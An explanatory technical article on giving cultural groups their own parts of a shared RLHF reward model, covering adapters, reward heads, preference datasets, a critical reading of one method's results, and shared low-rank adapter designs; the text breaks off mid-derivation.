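# Culture-specific adapters, heads and expert models on a shared reward model

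## What is a reward model, and why give different cultures different parts of it?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, an estimate of how much people would like that answer. Developers use these numbers to train language models, the networks behind chatbots, as part of a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They usually combine all their labellers' judgments, drop the record of who judged what, and train a single pooled reward model for all users. Researchers who find this unsatisfactory can train a separate network for each culture, but this is expensive and needs many labels from each. They can also share one large network across cultures and give each culture a small part of its own.

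In this literature, "culture" usually means a country, because the datasets record countries. Some designs instead use a demographic profile (country, religion, age) or a political community, and much of the mathematics comes from work on individual users. Some designs have also been used only in models that write answers, not in reward models. A result for one of these cases needs further argument before it can be applied to another.

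### From pairs of answers to a trained policy

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model answers a set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In this step the language model is called the "policy", the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Lambert describes RLHF as now one of several training stages, alongside instruction tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Cultural differences mostly concern answers that no program can check, so training has to account for them through the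 reward model.

The second step starts from comparisons. A labeller looks at a prompt and two answers, A and B, and picks one. To turn picks into scores, developers normally use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for answer A. Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.8. The difference is 1.2, and sigmoid(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts that about 77 in 100 labellers would pick A. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual picks more likely. The loss for each pair is −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer). In this example it is 0.26 if the labeller picked A and 1.46 if the labeller picked B, so a surprising pick changes the weights more. A score has no meaning by itself because only the difference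 between scores enters the formula. Scores of 102.0 and 100.8 would give the same prediction.

An early and influential example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. They agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models are usually judged by held-out accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher. OpenAI's reward models reached 72.4% for labellers whose rankings were in the training data and 69.6% for labellers whose rankings were not. An accuracy of around 70% can therefore be close to the rate at which people agree with one another. But the contractors had passed a screening test, and over 96% of the data was in English. In such a group, it is natural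 to treat disagreement as noise and average it away.

In the third step the developers maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

over prompts x and answers y that the policy writes. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. Without this brake, training can push the policy towards answers that score well and that people do not like. The labellers themselves have no further say at this stage. If the reward model has averaged a disagreement away, no trace of it reaches the policy.

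### Backbone, head and adapter

Developers build a reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small linear layer. This new layer is called the reward head, and the rest of the network is the backbone. The backbone turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, the hidden state h. The head multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get the reward, r = w · h. If h has 4,096 entries, a common size, the head has 4,096 weights, while the backbone has billions.

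Retraining the backbone for every new purpose takes a lot of compute. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), short for low-rank adaptation, proposed a way to change it with much less. The method freezes one of the network's weight matrices, W, which has d rows and k columns, and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses W + BA. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank, not the reward. Training changes only B and A. B starts as all zeros, so at first the adapted network behaves exactly like the original.

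A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536, or one 256th as many. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice in GPT-3, whose matrices had a full rank of 12,288. They also calculated that a hundred fully retrained copies of GPT-3 would take about 35 terabytes, while one copy with a hundred adapters would take about 354 gigabytes. This saving makes adapters attractive for serving a hundred countries, with one adapter for each. Adding BA permanently into W does not slow the model, but requests from countries with different adapters then cannot easily share a batch. Keeping the adapters separate solves that but makes each request somewhat slower.

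### What pooling loses

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of the problem with a single reward. Suppose 51% of a model's users prefer the first of two answers to a subjective question and 49% prefer the second. A system that cannot tell users apart can always give the first answer, which leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, or it can give each answer as often as people prefer it, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

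A pooled reward model fitted to these labels has a score gap of ln(0.51/0.49), about 0.04, between the answers. The gap would be the same if every person were almost indifferent between them. The labels come from two very different populations, but the pooled score does not distinguish those populations.

Barreto and colleagues put the loss into a formula. Let z be the probability that a particular person prefers A, and let E stand for the average over people. If the system must choose before it knows who is asking, the best it can do is please a share max(E[z], 1 − E[z]) of them. If it knows who is asking, it can please E[max(z, 1 − z)], and

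E[max(z, 1 − z)] ≥ max(E[z], 1 − E[z]).

With firm preferences split 51 to 49, knowing the person raises the share from 0.51 to 1. If everyone has z = 0.51, both sides equal 0.51 and the knowledge is worth nothing. The change this asks of the data is small: each label must carry an anonymous identifier for the person who gave it. (They also prove a bound on the learning error, in which the number of raters matters as well as the number of labels.)

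Their argument is about individual people. The inequality also holds if z is the share of a country that prefers A, but the gain is then smaller. If 70% of one country and 40% of another of equal size prefer A, a system that ignores country gives everyone A and pleases 55% of people. A system that uses country gives A in the first and B in the second, which pleases 70% and 60%, or 65% on average. If the shares are instead 70% and 60%, A is the better choice in both countries, and using country changes nothing. For a choice between two answers, then, cultural information helps only when the countries' majorities prefer different answers.

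*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday chatbot prompts. Three of the answers were prepared to represent the two poles and the middle of a value dimension, such as secular versus traditional. In all five countries, people were spread widely across the dimensions, with a substantial share in every quadrant. A reward for "Brazil" therefore still averages over much disagreement among Brazilians. The argument for using groups is practical, since a new user has given no labels yet but their country may already be known.

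There is also a reason to keep part of the reward model shared. *CuMA* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates tasks with one best answer for everybody, such as mathematics or compliance with safety rules, from tasks where conflicting answers can be valid at once. For tasks with one best answer, a separate model per culture would use scarce labels to relearn what the other models already contain.

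### Four places for a group part

A group part is whatever belongs to one cultural group alone. Designers have put it in four places:

1. A whole fine-tuned copy of the reward model. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, train one for each of seven countries, all from the same starting model.
2. An adapter. Sun and colleagues attach eight LoRA adapters to a frozen backbone, and a small network called a router activates two of them according to the text and the user's demographic profile. The adapters are not assigned to countries in advance, and the model writes answers; it is not a reward model.
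3. A head or a weight vector. In the reward models of Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, shared parameters produce several scores for each answer, and each person has a short list of weights for adding them up. Barreto and colleagues use the same idea and call the shared scores reward features. Both designs are for individuals.
4. A separate expert model. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) trains six small language models, each on news or social media text of one political leaning, and a large language model draws on their comments when it answers. This too is a design for writing answers.

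A group's own share of the parameters ranges from billions of numbers for a full copy of the model to a handful for a weight vector. A handful is easy to fit, so for a new user, Bose and colleagues freeze the shared scores and estimate only the weights from a few labelled pairs, which is called few-shot adaptation. But weights can only combine the scores that the shared parameters already produce. If none of those scores reflects respect for elders, for example, no choice of weights will add it. These options can also be used together, and Bose and colleagues allow for LoRA adapters in the backbone underneath the shared scores.

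### Four datasets

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers from 1 to 100. Each rating is linked to a profile of the rater, so researchers can turn the ratings into preference pairs and sort them by country. All participants speak English, and the sample leans Western. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised fine-tuning, counts 300 people in each of the British and American samples, which leaves about 900 for the other 73 countries, or about 12 per country on average.

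Community Alignment, a dataset from Zhang and colleagues that is separate from their survey of 15,000 people, holds 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Zhang and colleagues deliberately varied the values in the candidate answers because the PRISM answers had turned out to be too similar. When they had an AI judge relabel the PRISM pairs for a preference such as traditional values, policies fine-tuned on those pairs beat the original model barely more often than chance. With deliberately varied answers, the win rate rose to roughly 70–90%. The experiment tested policies, but varied answers should also help a group's part of a reward model, because that part can learn only the differences that its answer pairs contain.

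*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) presents GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two international opinion surveys, with the share of respondents in each country who chose each option. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, 83% of Russian respondents and 41% of American respondents chose the economy. Oh and colleagues test a reward model on this dataset by using each question as the prompt and each option as an answer, then checking whether the model's scores rank the options in the same order as the country's shares.

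WorldValuesBench, by Zhao, Mondal and colleagues (2024), contains more than 20 million examples drawn from the World Values Survey. Each example pairs a respondent's background and one of 239 value questions with the rating they gave. The data covers about 93,000 respondents from 64 countries or territories.

PRISM and Community Alignment record what people thought of a language model's answers, which is what a reward model has to predict. GlobalOpinionQA and WorldValuesBench record people's opinions about the world. A Russian who puts the economy before democracy may still want a chatbot to lay out both sides, so success at predicting those opinions is weaker evidence that a model can predict which answers people prefer.

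### Serving one culture or combining several

The group parts can be used in two ways, and *Modular Pluralism* does both. In its "steerable" mode, the large model selects the comment from the community that best fits an attribute, such as a political party, and bases its answer on it. In its "distributional" mode, the large model produces a set of answer probabilities for each community's comment and averages them, weighted by, for example, each party's share of registered voters.

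Developers face the same choice with rewards. To serve one culture at a time, they can score answers with that culture's part alone and never have to compare cultures. To train one policy for everybody, they must merge the parts into a composite score, by a weighted sum or some other rule, and the 51/49 problem becomes a problem of choosing weights. Suppose one country's part scores A 2.0 higher than B, and another's scores B 1.0 higher than A. A wins by 0.5 with equal weights, but B wins by 0.1 if the weights are 0.3 and 0.7. It is also unclear whether a gap of 2.0 in one country means a preference twice as strong as a gap of 1.0 in the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a large gap means that a country's labellers consistently pick the same answer, but they may not care much about the choice.

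## What happens when each country gets its own reward model?

The most direct way to give a country its own reward model is to keep training an existing one on that country's labels. Oh and colleagues did this for seven countries in PRISM: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They left out the United States and the United Kingdom, whose preferences they treat as the majority view, and countries with 20 respondents or fewer. Their method, Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization (SCPO), changes which of a country's labels the training uses and how much each label counts.

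They started from two existing reward models, a small one from OpenAssistant (an open-source chatbot project) and Tülu 3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. The unmodified starting model also serves as the "general model", a stand-in for majority opinion that they compare with a country's labels. For Tülu, they trained LoRA adapters instead of whole copies of the network, but they still trained each country's adapter separately.

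### The filter and the weight

Let y+ be the answer that a participant preferred, y− the other answer, and r the general model's score. The general model gives the participant's choice a probability of

p = sigmoid(r(y+) − r(y−)).

The filter keeps a pair only if p is below a threshold τ, on the reasoning that the other pairs add little because the general model has already learned the preferences in them. With τ = 0.5, it keeps the pairs on which the general model would have picked the other answer. With τ = 0.7, the value Oh and colleagues settled on, it also keeps pairs on which the general model agrees weakly. On the OpenAssistant model, the filter keeps 41% of the pairs at τ = 0.5 and 58% at τ = 0.7.

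The filter compares each pair's label with the general model's scores, so somebody has to label the pair first. Oh and colleagues describe SCPO as up to 280% more data-efficient than training on everything, but it reduces only the data used for training, not the labelling, so it doesn't help a country with few labels.

The weight decides how much each remaining pair counts:

W = min(exp((r(y+) − r(y−)) / β), 1)

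loss = −W · log sigmoid(s(y+) − s(y−))

Here s is the score from the country's model, which is the one being trained. This β is a temperature, unrelated to the β that sets the penalty for moving a policy. At β = 1, the exponential is the odds p/(1 − p). If the general model gives the country's choice a probability of 0.4, the weight is 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. If it gives 0.1, the weight is 0.1/0.9 = 0.11. Any pair with p of 0.5 or more gets the full weight of 1. A higher β brings the weights closer together, and at β = 4 the same two pairs would get 0.90 and 0.58.

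The filter selects pairs on which the country and the general model disagree, but the weight reduces the influence of the pairs on which they disagree most. Most of the influence therefore comes from mild disagreements and from the weak agreements that a threshold of 0.7 lets through.

Oh and colleagues describe the weight in words that do not match its formula. They use "divergence" for how extreme a response is, and illustrate it with single responses that contain crude language, stray computer code or a political opinion they call unwarranted. They also describe the pairs with high weights as "subtle differences". The formula measures neither extremeness nor subtlety. It depends only on the gap between two scores, and it gives full weight to every pair on which the general model agrees with the label, however strongly. The general model agrees with the label in two of their four examples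 of subtle differences. In one of these, a Canadian had asked about wealth inequality, and the general model already gave the Canadian's choice a probability of 0.89.

### Accuracy on PRISM

On the OpenAssistant model, ordinary fine-tuning on a country's labels raised average held-out accuracy from 58.55% to 62.12%, and tuned SCPO raised it to 63.42%. Oh and colleagues also report accuracy on the test pairs where the general model disagrees with the label, so the general model scores zero on these pairs by definition. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

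| Training (OpenAssistant model, average of seven countries) | All test pairs | General model disagrees with the label | General model agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (general model) | 58.55 | 0 | 100 |
| Ordinary country fine-tuning | 62.12 | 27.37 | about 87 |
| Filter alone | 46.87 | 63.01 | about 36 |
| Weight alone | 61.13 | 18.21 | about 91 |
| Filter and weight, untuned | 62.72 | 40.57 | about 78 |
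| Filter and weight, tuned | 63.42 | 28.69 | about 88 |

The gains on Tülu were much smaller. The general model scored 62.55, ordinary fine-tuning 62.86, and the best version of SCPO, which uses the weight and no filter, 63.01. Adding the filter lowered the average to 61.36, or 61.79 after tuning, both below the general model. Even without any country's labels, Tülu did slightly better than the OpenAssistant model did after ordinary fine-tuning on them. Some of what the small model learned from Chileans or Canadians may therefore be general features of good answers that a better model has already learned.

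### Why filtering alone fails

Filtering alone is by far the worst method in the table. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter keeps only the pairs that the general model ranked in the wrong order. A reward head computes w · h, so replacing w with −w reverses every ranking and fits all the remaining pairs. Nothing in the filtered data penalises this, because the filter has removed the pairs that would.

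The filtered model picked the country's answer in 63% of the cases that the general model got wrong (the disagreement subset), but in only about 36% of the cases that it got right, which is worse than chance. Israel was the extreme case, with accuracy of 73.65% on the disagreement subset and 39.67% overall. These models had partly learned to contradict the general model. Oh and colleagues therefore warn against treating high accuracy on the disagreement subset as a sign of cultural fit, and it is a poor one when accuracy elsewhere is low.

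The weight limits the damage because it is smallest for the pairs that require the largest reversal. The higher threshold also helps because it restores some pairs on which the general model was right, and these get full weight.

To test whether any smaller training set would have done as well, Oh and colleagues trained with the same weights on random subsets of each country's pairs, equal in size to the filtered set. Over three draws, the random subsets averaged 60.26%, against 63.73% for the filtered pairs in the same experiment. Mexico and Chile account for much of the difference, with gaps of eight and six points, while in South Africa the random subset did better by 1.4 points.

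The choice of pairs clearly matters here, but a random subset with weights is a weak baseline. It scores below ordinary fine-tuning on all the labels, which needs no filter or weights and reached 62.12%. SCPO beats that simpler method by 1.3 points.

### Are the gains larger than the noise?

Oh and colleagues ran each setting three times per country. According to *Multi-Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, an earlier draft of the same work, the error bars come from shuffling the training data with different random seeds. They show how much the result depends on the order of the training data, but not how much it depends on which people were in the test set.

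Even by this lenient standard, the results are mixed. Tuned SCPO clearly beats ordinary fine-tuning in South Africa (64.17 ± 0.41 against 61.80 ± 0.31), Canada (66.09 ± 0.16 against 63.58 ± 0.93) and Israel (67.84 ± 0.54 against 65.96 ± 1.12). In Mexico it gains 2.5 points, but the error bars overlap slightly (63.39 ± 1.25 against 60.93 ± 1.52). The differences in Chile, New Zealand and Australia are under half a point and within the error bars, with ordinary fine-tuning slightly ahead in Chile and New Zealand.

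On Tülu, the weight alone beats ordinary fine-tuning by two to three points in South Africa and Israel but loses by 3.8 points in New Zealand and 2.5 in Canada. All four differences exceed the error bars, but they nearly cancel, leaving an average gain of 0.15.

The test sets are small. The accuracy of a single run must be a whole number of correct pairs divided by the number of pairs, and the percentages in the appendix fit the following sizes:

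| Country | Test pairs (inferred) |
|---|---|
| Mexico | 122 |
| South Africa | 281 |
| Israel | 284 |
| Canada | 346 |
| New Zealand | 359 |
| Australia | 411 |
| Chile | 462 |

With 122 pairs, one pair changes accuracy by 0.8 points, and an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 4.4 points. With 462 pairs, the standard error is still 2.3 points. Comparing two models on the same pairs is more precise, because only the pairs on which they differ matter. If two fine-tuned models differ on 10 to 20% of pairs, the standard error of the difference between their seven-country averages is roughly 0.7 to 1.0 points. The 3.6-point gain from ordinary fine-tuning on the small model is several times that. The further 1.3 points from SCPO are less than two standard errors, and the Tülu gains are well under one.

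Even these figures rest on the optimistic assumption that every pair is independent. Oh and colleagues put 15% of PRISM's participants in the test set, and PRISM has only about 900 participants outside its British and American samples. Even if all 900 came from these seven countries, the test sets would average 19 people each, and each person would have supplied about 17 pairs. When Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to rank 21 language models, even samples of 100 people gave noisy results.

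The labels also add noise. Participants rated answers on a slider without seeing the number, yet in one of Oh and colleagues' Chilean examples, a rating of 94 over 93 is counted as a preference. Kirk and colleagues used a tie threshold of five points in their own ranking.

Tuning probably inflates SCPO's gain a little as well. Oh and colleagues tried nine thresholds and eleven values of β, and the accuracies in these sweeps are consistent with the test-set sizes in the main results. If they chose the best settings on the test pairs, part of the 1.3-point gain is luck. Without tuning, the filter and weight together gained 0.6 points over ordinary fine-tuning. Oh and colleagues also say that SCPO wins in six of the seven countries, but that count uses the best version for each country. The tuned version alone wins in five.

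### Is it the country or the dataset?

None of these comparisons includes a single model fine-tuned on the labels of all seven countries together. Without one, it is hard to know how much of the gain from 58.55 to 62.12 comes from learning each country's preferences and how much comes from learning patterns common to all of PRISM. PRISM limited answers to about 50 words, and Kirk and colleagues found that participants gave lower ratings to refusals and to phrases in which a model says it has no opinions. A reward model could learn such patterns from any country's labels. Scoring Mexican pairs with the model fine-tuned on Chilean labels would be another easy way to separate the two effects.

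*PRISM-X* gives some reason to expect a pooled model to do well. In that study, 530 returning PRISM participants compared answer-writing models without knowing which was which. A model fitted to each person's own labels was only marginally better than one fine-tuned on everybody's. The result may not hold for countries and reward models, since the study tested individuals and answer-writing models, but SCPO needs the same kind of comparison between separate and pooled models.

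The newer method in *PALMs* (2026) does not use a separate model for each country. It predicts people's choices from written rationales based on constructs such as values and cultural norms, with no training on the task itself. It correctly predicted 68.70% of Brazilian choices and 64.20% of Indian choices in PRISM, about five points more than Google's Gemini in each case. These results show that accuracy in the 60s on PRISM does not require a separately trained network for each country, but they do not show which method is better, because neither Brazil nor India is among SCPO's seven countries.

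### The survey result

SCPO's most impressive result is on GlobalOpinionQA. Oh and colleagues compared the distribution of a reward model's scores over the answer options with the distribution of the country's actual answers. They measured the match as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two distributions, so 100% would be a perfect match. SCPO averaged 89.68% and the general model 82.99%. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023), which uses a separate module to infer a group's preferences from a few examples, scored 83.27%.

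The average covers Chile, Australia, Mexico and Canada. The dataset has no South African answers, and Oh and colleagues left out New Zealand and Israel because ordinary fine-tuning had beaten SCPO there on PRISM. They therefore selected the countries partly on SCPO's success. Their reason held for Israel in the earlier draft, but in the final results tuned SCPO beats ordinary fine-tuning there by 1.9 points. The survey table is unchanged from the draft.

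Oddly, SCPO gains about nine points in three of the four countries (Chile, Mexico and Canada) and loses 0.3 in Australia. Better cultural knowledge could produce this pattern, but so could a change in the scale of the scores. Suppose 60% of people in a country pick the first of two options. A model that scores that option 0.4 higher than the other implies a share of 60%, a near-perfect match, while a model that scores it 2.0 higher implies 88%. Both models rank the options correctly, but the first looks much better aligned.

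Training on pairs that the general model got wrong could easily shrink its gaps. In the draft, the best version on PRISM used the filter for Chile, Mexico and Canada, and the weight alone for Australia. If Oh and colleagues tested each country's best version on the survey, the large gains appeared in exactly the countries where the filter was used.

Two more rows in the table would help to decide this. One is ordinary fine-tuning on each country's labels. Without it, readers cannot separate the effect of SCPO from the effect of any training on those labels. The other is a uniform guess that gives every option the same share, as Zhao, Dang and Grover included in their own tests. A model that merely flattened its scores would move towards that guess.

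### Does the weight throw away culture?

The main objection to SCPO is that its central formula gives almost no weight to what may be the clearest cultural differences in the data, such as when Chileans strongly prefer an answer that the general model scores very low. The table above shows that the weight made the country's model more like the general one. In cases where the general model did not match the country's preference, the small model matched it 27% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 18% with the weight alone.

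Oh and colleagues reply that this is a safeguard, because cultural alignment should not become a way to entrench biased or harmful content in the name of representation. The extreme responses they print partly support this view. For example, one participant was happy with an answer that ended in a block of stray code, and few people would want a reward model to learn from that participant.

They also tested the opposite policy, which multiplies the loss by the inverse odds when the general model disagrees, so that a pair with p = 0.1 gets a weight of nine. Accuracy fell to 56.62%, below the general model's. This suggests that strong disagreements contain a lot of noise. The test is harsh, though, because the inverse weight has no upper limit, so a few pairs can dominate training.

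A strong disagreement can also mean that the general model is wrong. One Canadian asked whether they were too old to start learning Japanese, and preferred an answer about how hard the language is to one that began by claiming to be 58 and to have always wanted to learn a new language. Nothing about that choice is especially Canadian, but the general model scored the preferred answer at −1.5 and the other at 4.75. This useful correction therefore gets a weight of exp(−6.25), or about 0.002, which is one five-hundredth of the weight of an ordinary pair. The formula doesn't distinguish such a mistake by the general model from a careless label or a real difference between cultures.

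The choice of general model therefore matters. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, warns that reward models can pass unwanted social biases on to the systems trained with them. If the general model is biased against a group's way of speaking or arguing, the weight will make it harder for the group's own labels to correct that bias.

Oh and colleagues partly concede this. New Zealand did best at β = 4, the mildest weighting they tried, with 63.23% against 62.58% for ordinary fine-tuning, and they suggest that stronger weighting may have removed useful information there. They also say developers can lower the threshold to get a stronger cultural signal. In their sweep, setting τ = 0.1 raises accuracy on the disagreement subset to 53.70% but reduces overall accuracy to 45.55%. They describe the subset as a measurement convenience and say it would take ethnographic work to find out whether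 it captures authentic cultural values.

### English-speaking samples of seven countries

Oh and colleagues trained their models only on English data, and they caution that the models may not carry over to preferences expressed in Spanish in Chile and Mexico, or in Hebrew in Israel. The difference in language may matter a good deal. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues collected native speakers' judgments of 31,700 responses to culturally specific questions, and found that a modest amount of this data improved the cultural awareness of several language models. They studied models that write answers rather than reward models, but their result suggests that native speakers' labels contain something that English labels may lack.

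Oh and colleagues also acknowledge that a national average can hide the views of minorities. PRISM may not capture even the national average, because its participants are English-speaking crowdworkers. The "Mexican" reward model was trained on feedback from Mexicans who take online studies in English, and they may differ from other Mexicans in education and outlook.

Reward models trained separately for each country also can't learn from each other's labels. If Chileans and Mexicans share a preference, each country's model must learn it from its own small set of labels. Adapters that share some of their parameters across countries could learn it once.

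## How can adapters for different cultures share parameters?

The simplest set of adapters shares nothing except the frozen backbone. Each culture has its own LoRA adapter, trained on that culture's data, and the system switches to it for users from that culture. *From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu et al., 2025) compares such a set for ten cultures with one adapter trained on all ten. *CultureRL* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) makes a similar comparison for nine countries. Both papers study language models that write answers, not reward models, so their results only suggest what a reward model might gain from sharing.

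### Ten separate adapters

Adilazuarda and colleagues define a culture by language and region, so "Spanish" stands for Argentina and Mexico, and "Arabic" for Iraq and Jordan. They trained a rank-64 adapter for each culture on answers its members gave to the World Values Survey. They then had the adapted models judge 68,607 texts for offensive language, hate speech, spam and similar problems. They scored the models by F1, which is high only if a model catches most of the bad texts and wrongly flags few others.

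On the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1 8B, the separate adapters lowered the average F1 from 30.00 to 27.98. On the base version, they raised it from 23.77 to 27.21 and cut the share of unusable answers from 20% to 15%, so Adilazuarda and colleagues suspect that the base model mainly learned to follow instructions better.

They also tested every adapter on every culture. If each adapter had learned its own culture, it should have scored highest on that culture's test set. With the instruction-tuned model, only the Chinese and Spanish adapters did so, and the Spanish adapter scored highest on eight of the ten sets. On the Arabic texts, the Arabic adapter's score was just 42% of the Spanish adapter's. The paper calls this cultural interference, but adapters that share no parameters cannot interfere with one another. More likely, all ten learned much the same thing from the survey data,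 some more successfully than others.

Adding NormAd, a collection of short stories about everyday social norms, raised the average score of a culture's own (home) adapter from 0.76 with survey data alone to 0.88. But the average for adapters from other cultures also rose, from about 0.72 to 0.80, so the home adapter's advantage grew only from 0.04 to 0.08 in the published cross-test scores. With the stories, Spanish was the only culture whose home adapter scored highest. The paper's measure of distinctiveness, which divides the home adapter's score by the best adapter's score and averages the result over cultures, rose from 0.76 to 0.89. A high value does not prove that the adapters differ, because ten identical adapters would score a perfect 1.

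Small samples could explain some of this. NormAd supplied 239 examples for Arabic, 35 for Turkish and 27 for Korean. Adilazuarda and colleagues name overfitting as a risk for cultures with few examples, but they did not vary the sample size to test it. Their scores also don't closely follow sample size. With the stories added, the Turkish adapter came within 2% of the best score on Turkish texts, while the Arabic adapter fell 20% short of the best score on Arabic texts.

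On the instruction-tuned model, the single adapter trained on all ten cultures' survey answers averaged 34.57, against 27.98 for the separate adapters, and scored higher in every culture except Greek. On the base model the two averages were almost equal (27.39 and 27.21), but the Greek score fell from 36.08 with the separate adapter to 15.11 with the pooled one. The pooled adapter had more training data than any separate one, so its advantage may come from extra training on the task and have little to do with culture.

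### Nine countries, separately and together

The *CultureRL* experiments used a smaller model, Qwen2.5 3B, and 500 training questions per country. During training, another language model compared each answer with norms drawn from the country's World Values Survey responses and gave it +1 for supporting a norm, −1 for contradicting one and 0 for being unrelated. Zhao and colleagues trained one model per country, and then one model for all nine countries. The averages below are calculated from their country scores.

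| Test | Separate models | Joint model | Countries where the joint model did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with World Values Survey answers (higher is better) | 79.5 | 82.8 | 8 of 9 |
| Distance from Hofstede's scores for national culture (lower is better) | 120.0 | 117.7 | 4 of 9 |
| Content moderation, F1 (higher is better) | 48.3 | 48.2 | 2 of 9 |

Joint training clearly helped only on the survey that was also the source of the norms. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same nine countries gave a similar result, improving survey performance for every country but slightly reducing average performance on moderation.

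On the survey, well-resourced countries gained 4.8 points from joint training and poorly resourced ones gained 1.2, though one might expect the opposite. All nine countries had the same number of training questions, so this comparison doesn't show how joint training affects a country with few labels.

### One common matrix, one personal matrix

Adapters for different cultures can share some of their parameters and keep the rest separate, which is a compromise between separate adapters and a single pooled one. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a design, called P-ShareLoRA. The paper's reward models are trained for individual labellers, not for cultures.

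An ordinary LoRA adapter adds the product BA to a frozen matrix. P-ShareLoRA uses

matrix for person i = Θ₀ + B·W_i

where Θ₀ is the frozen matrix, B is the same for everyone, and W_i replaces A and belongs to person i. When an input reaches the layer, W_i reduces it to r numbers, where r is the rank. B then turns those numbers into a change in the layer's output. W_i thus determines which inputs a person's adapter reacts to, and B fixes the r directions in which anybody's adapter can move the output.

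If one of these directions makes the reward depend more on formality, one person's W_i could activate it for questions about work and another's for questions about family. But no W_i can produce a direction that B lacks. A version for countries would give each country its own W_i.

Training takes four steps:

1. Train one ordinary adapter on everyone's labels, ignoring who gave them. This is the warm-up.
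2. Keep its B as the common matrix, and give each person a copy of its other matrix as a starting W_i.
3. Draw a labelled pair at random, score both answers with that labeller's adapter, and compute the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Update B and that labeller's W_i, and leave all the other personal matrices alone. Repeat this for the rest of the training.
4. Train a separate policy for each person on that person's reward model.

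B therefore learns from every pair, while W_i learns directly from only one person's pairs. Liu and colleagues tried three versions, with no warm-up, a warm-up of 0.3 passes through the data, and a warm-up of two passes. Each version had three passes in total.

### What sharing saves

For a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, rank-8 adapters and 50 cultural groups, giving each group a separate adapter takes 50 × 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) parameters in total. Sharing B across the groups reduces the total to 8 × (4,096 + 50 × 4,096). The table also includes two designs that change only the reward head.

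| Design | Shared parameters | Each group's own | Total for 50 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters | 0 | 65,536 | 3,276,800 |
| Adapters with a common B | 32,768 | 32,768 | 1,671,168 |
| Separate full reward heads | 0 | 4,096 | 204,800 |
| Eight shared features, one weight vector per group | 32,768 | 8 | 33,168 |

Sharing one B matrix across cultures saves 49% of the adapter parameters. The table's two rows for heads show far fewer parameters than the rows for adapters, and the gap is wider in a real network, which has one reward head but many matrices that could carry an adapter.

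The number of parameters that must be learned from each group's own labels matters more than storage, since even three million parameters are few beside a backbone with billions. With a common B, each group still has 32,768 parameters of its own for every adapted matrix.

### The theorem

Liu and colleagues prove a bound on what people lose when a policy learns from an estimated reward model instead of their true preferences. Let N be the number of people and n the number of pairs each of them labels. The matrix has d₁ rows and d₂ columns, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. To bring the average loss down to ε plus a bias, each person must label a number of pairs of the order of

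n ≈ (r·d₁/N + r·d₂) · log(N/δ) / ε

B has r·d₁ entries. Everybody's labels help to estimate them, so the N people divide that cost. W_i has r·d₂ entries, and person i bears that cost alone. For full fine-tuning, the bracket becomes d₁·d₂. (The bound has a square root that implies 1/ε² and not 1/ε, but the bracket, which is what separates the designs, stays the same.)

The corresponding count for separate adapters is r·d₁ + r·d₂. In the example above, that is 65,536, compared with about 33,400 when 50 groups share B. The second figure cannot fall below 32,768, however many groups there are. For square matrices, sharing B can therefore at most halve the labels each group needs, which is useful but not enough for a country with a dozen participants. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so these figures are only good for comparing designs.

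The guarantee assumes that labels follow a Bradley–Terry-type model, that the network can represent everyone's true reward, and that small changes to the parameters change the reward smoothly. The labelled pairs must also be varied and numerous enough to tell different reward functions apart. Training must find the best-fitting parameters, which gradient descent on a large network does not guarantee.

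The bias comes from differences between people. Imagine writing down the ideal change to the matrix for each person and placing all N changes side by side in one wide matrix. A singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, splits this wide matrix into independent directions with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ and so on. A common B of rank r can keep only r of them. The loss is the sum of the squared strengths of all the others:

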